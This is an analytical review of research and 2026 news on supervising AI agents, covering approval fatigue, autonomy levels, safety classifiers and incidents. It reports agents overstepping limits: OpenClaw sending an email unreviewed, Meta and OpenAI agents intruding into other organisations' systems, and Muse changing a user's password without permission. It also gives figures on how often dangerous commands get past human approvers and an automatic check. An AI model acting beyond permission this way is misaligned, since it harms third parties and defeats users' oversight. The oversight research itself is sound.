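In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied what people new to AI agents want from them. They recruited 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, and 12 had tried a tool that acts on a user's behalf, but none had used OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the study. Each student used OpenClaw for five tasks, with made-up documents and a test email account, and rated it after each task on scales from 1 to 5.

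| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. One admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it did so competently, but regrets that it acted without asking.

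They distinguish this from automation surprise, which matters for design because a clearer account of what the agent has done would reduce confusion but would come too late for someone who wanted to reread the email. The study also found ordinary surprises. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved their schedule as a file, and one complained of not being told. Several noted that it had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline.

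The students were happy to delegate searching, comparing and planning, but not the final decision to send something. They would not have submitted an assignment without checking the file themselves. Afterwards, nine said they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks. Fifteen wanted better previews of its actions.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. Their evidence is that the assignment task had the highest stakes but one of the lower demands for approval. But in that task OpenClaw only picked out a file, without submitting it. The comparison is therefore between an agent that acts and one that advises, and the students might have objected just as strongly if OpenClaw had submitted the wrong essay.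 The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and a version of OpenClaw that showed a draft first would have removed the main complaint. Still, the email task's approval rating was 4.65 and the next highest was 2.85, a gap so large that task order and email quality probably do not fully explain it.

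### What changes with experience

The students used the agent for less than an hour. Anthropic's records cover people who had used Claude Code for hundreds of sessions. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

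Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people simply stop paying attention, but the figures could also rise for other reasons.

One possible explanation is that the users who stay differ from those who leave. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the share who always approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. And not every interruption catches an error. About a third of interruptions added missing technical context or corrections, while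 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

These users also chose the product, mostly for programming, where they can run the result to see whether it works. Someone using an agent for legal or medical work may have no comparable test. The records show that people who keep using an agent supervise it differently from beginners, but they don't include a count of the harmful actions that users failed to stop, which would be needed to tell whether the later style is safer.

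### The user's role as a scale of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on what the user does. Its example is a user asking an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans the work |
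| 2 | Collaborator | It drafts a plan that the user can edit, and they divide the tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | It leads the work and asks for the user's preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | It works alone unless it gets stuck or needs a password or a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | It does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The same agent could work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice rather than a result of the agent's ability. For example, a developer can make even a very capable agent wait for permission. Separating autonomy from ability is the most useful part of the proposal, and it is close to the distinction Bradshaw and colleagues drew between self-directedness and self-sufficiency.

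Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the five levels to help organisations rate the risks of agents they build themselves, and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank.

The old objection to giving a whole system a single level also applies to AI agents. Within half an hour of using the same agent, the students wanted almost no involvement in a file search but a firm veto over an email. Level 4 could allow for this because the user can specify which actions need approval. But then the list of actions matters more than the level. An agent that asks only for passwords and one that also asks before sending any message could both have a level 4 certificate.

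The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues tentatively linked the drawbacks of automation to machines that select actions. This suggests a possible weak point between levels 2 and 3, where the agent starts to lead the planning. If the link holds for AI agents, a user asked to sign off at level 4 may know too little about the work to judge it. However, none of the 18 experiments it covered involved an AI agent, and the results for professionals were mixed even with fixed-capability machines. A low level does not guarantee that users pay attention either, since people can rely too much on agents even at level 1, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

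The test Feng and colleagues propose for measuring the levels also mixes up ability and permission, which the scale was meant to separate. An evaluator would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add help in each round until the agent reached a target success rate. The more help the agent needed, the lower its level would be. A careless agent that deletes files without asking might need a lot of help to succeed, and would then look less autonomous than a competent agent that also deletes files without asking.

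### Approving each action

Approving individual actions fits Billings's principle that the responsible person must be in command, and it is what the students wanted for the email. The main evidence against it is how people behave when they have to approve a large number of actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users were careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

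The decline resembles the one in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge described. The testers may have been less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own code and mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that it would replace most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

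That check is a separate program that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding a tired human approver would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

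The arrangement also recreates one of Bainbridge's ironies. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to judge the difficult cases after a long time without practice, and perhaps without having followed the work.

Approval may work better if agents ask for it rarely. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about four times in 500 actions. Even the testers' early refusal rate of 17% is poor, but an email is easier to judge than a line of code, and people seem to check some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Many of those rejections may have been matters of taste, but they suggest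 that the users had read the plans.

This approach depends on recognising which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. The approach also affects who takes the blame. A user who approves a dangerous command when it is the sixtieth request she has received that afternoon is in much the same position as the supervisor who has three seconds to veto a recommendation.

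### Watching, with the right to interrupt

Anthropic, by contrast, argues from its February data that rules should ensure people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. This would suit the experienced users who already work that way.

Human-factors research suggests that people may not monitor agents reliably. People missed failures in the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, and drivers in the CD-changing experiment often looked away when they had a backup. As an agent improves, its monitor will see something worth stopping less often and may be more tempted to do something else.

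Monitoring also works only if the person can react before the harm is done. The MD-88 captain had a tenth of a second to react. A programmer may have ten minutes to notice that an agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program, and can usually restore the old version, but a sent email can't be taken back. It therefore makes sense to require approval for the few actions nobody can undo and to monitor the rest, though a trial would have to show whether people supervise well under that arrangement.

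Agents can also choose to hand a decision back to the user. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. This is like a takeover request from a car, except that the user has more time to respond. It should help with problems that the agent detects, but not when the agent confidently misreads a request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

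Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring in the flight simulation, so it might help if an agent occasionally gave part of a task back to its user. A company could also insert harmless test errors to keep users alert. People who bought an agent to save time might not accept either.

### Who answered for the incidents of 2026

Several agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and the companies that had built them gave different accounts of who was at fault.

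In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta attributed the breach to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the independent company it used for testing. Irregular said the cause was the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

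A mistake by the tester would explain how the model got internet access, but Meta had supplied the model and arranged the test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment, its monitoring, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. By pointing to an error, Meta had addressed what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call culpability. The senator was asking about what they call active responsibility, meaning whose job it had been to prevent such an error.

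Irregular controlled the set-up that failed, so it was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. But blaming a supplier can protect a company in a similar way, by drawing attention away from the company's own decisions. California's AB 316 would not prevent this, because it bars only the argument that the AI acted on its own.

Some critics found the later explanations inadequate. Meta had promised a full retrospective, but in September the newsletter writer Brittney Ball (2026) complained in *This Week In AI Docs* that the company had written just 15 words about the website its model breached. Irregular published its own account, and the cybersecurity news site The Record reported that a critic faulted it for giving no dates, naming nobody responsible for the corrections and offering no way to check them. Anthropic, by contrast, reviewed its incidents jointly with Irregular and said it was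 working with two of the three affected organisations and still trying to reach the third.

OpenAI had no supplier to blame for its best-known incident in Australia. In June, one of its agents entered a government portal for Medicare statistics without permission while researching public spending on medicines. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told the government on 10 September through a general email address. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the incident should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

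Kwon's statement came closer to accepting responsibility than Meta's first response did, but few formal consequences followed. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law, the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was not expected to face a penalty. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a new regulator and compulsory reporting of incidents. It will also consider making failure to prevent such behaviour a crime. Under that offence, the legal question would be what the company did to prevent the behaviour rather than what the agent intended, which may have no answer.

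The release of Muse raises the same question about a product that millions of people use. The Indian Express article *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* cites people familiar with an August meeting where Zuckerberg said Muse was ready despite the risks. Two of them said senior staff already knew that Muse had changed a user's password without permission in a test. Meta denies that pressure from a competitor drove the decision and says it had delayed the launch for several months to get it right. If the account is accurate, Meta could not have predicted which users Muse would act against, but it knew before the launch that the agent sometimes acted without permission.
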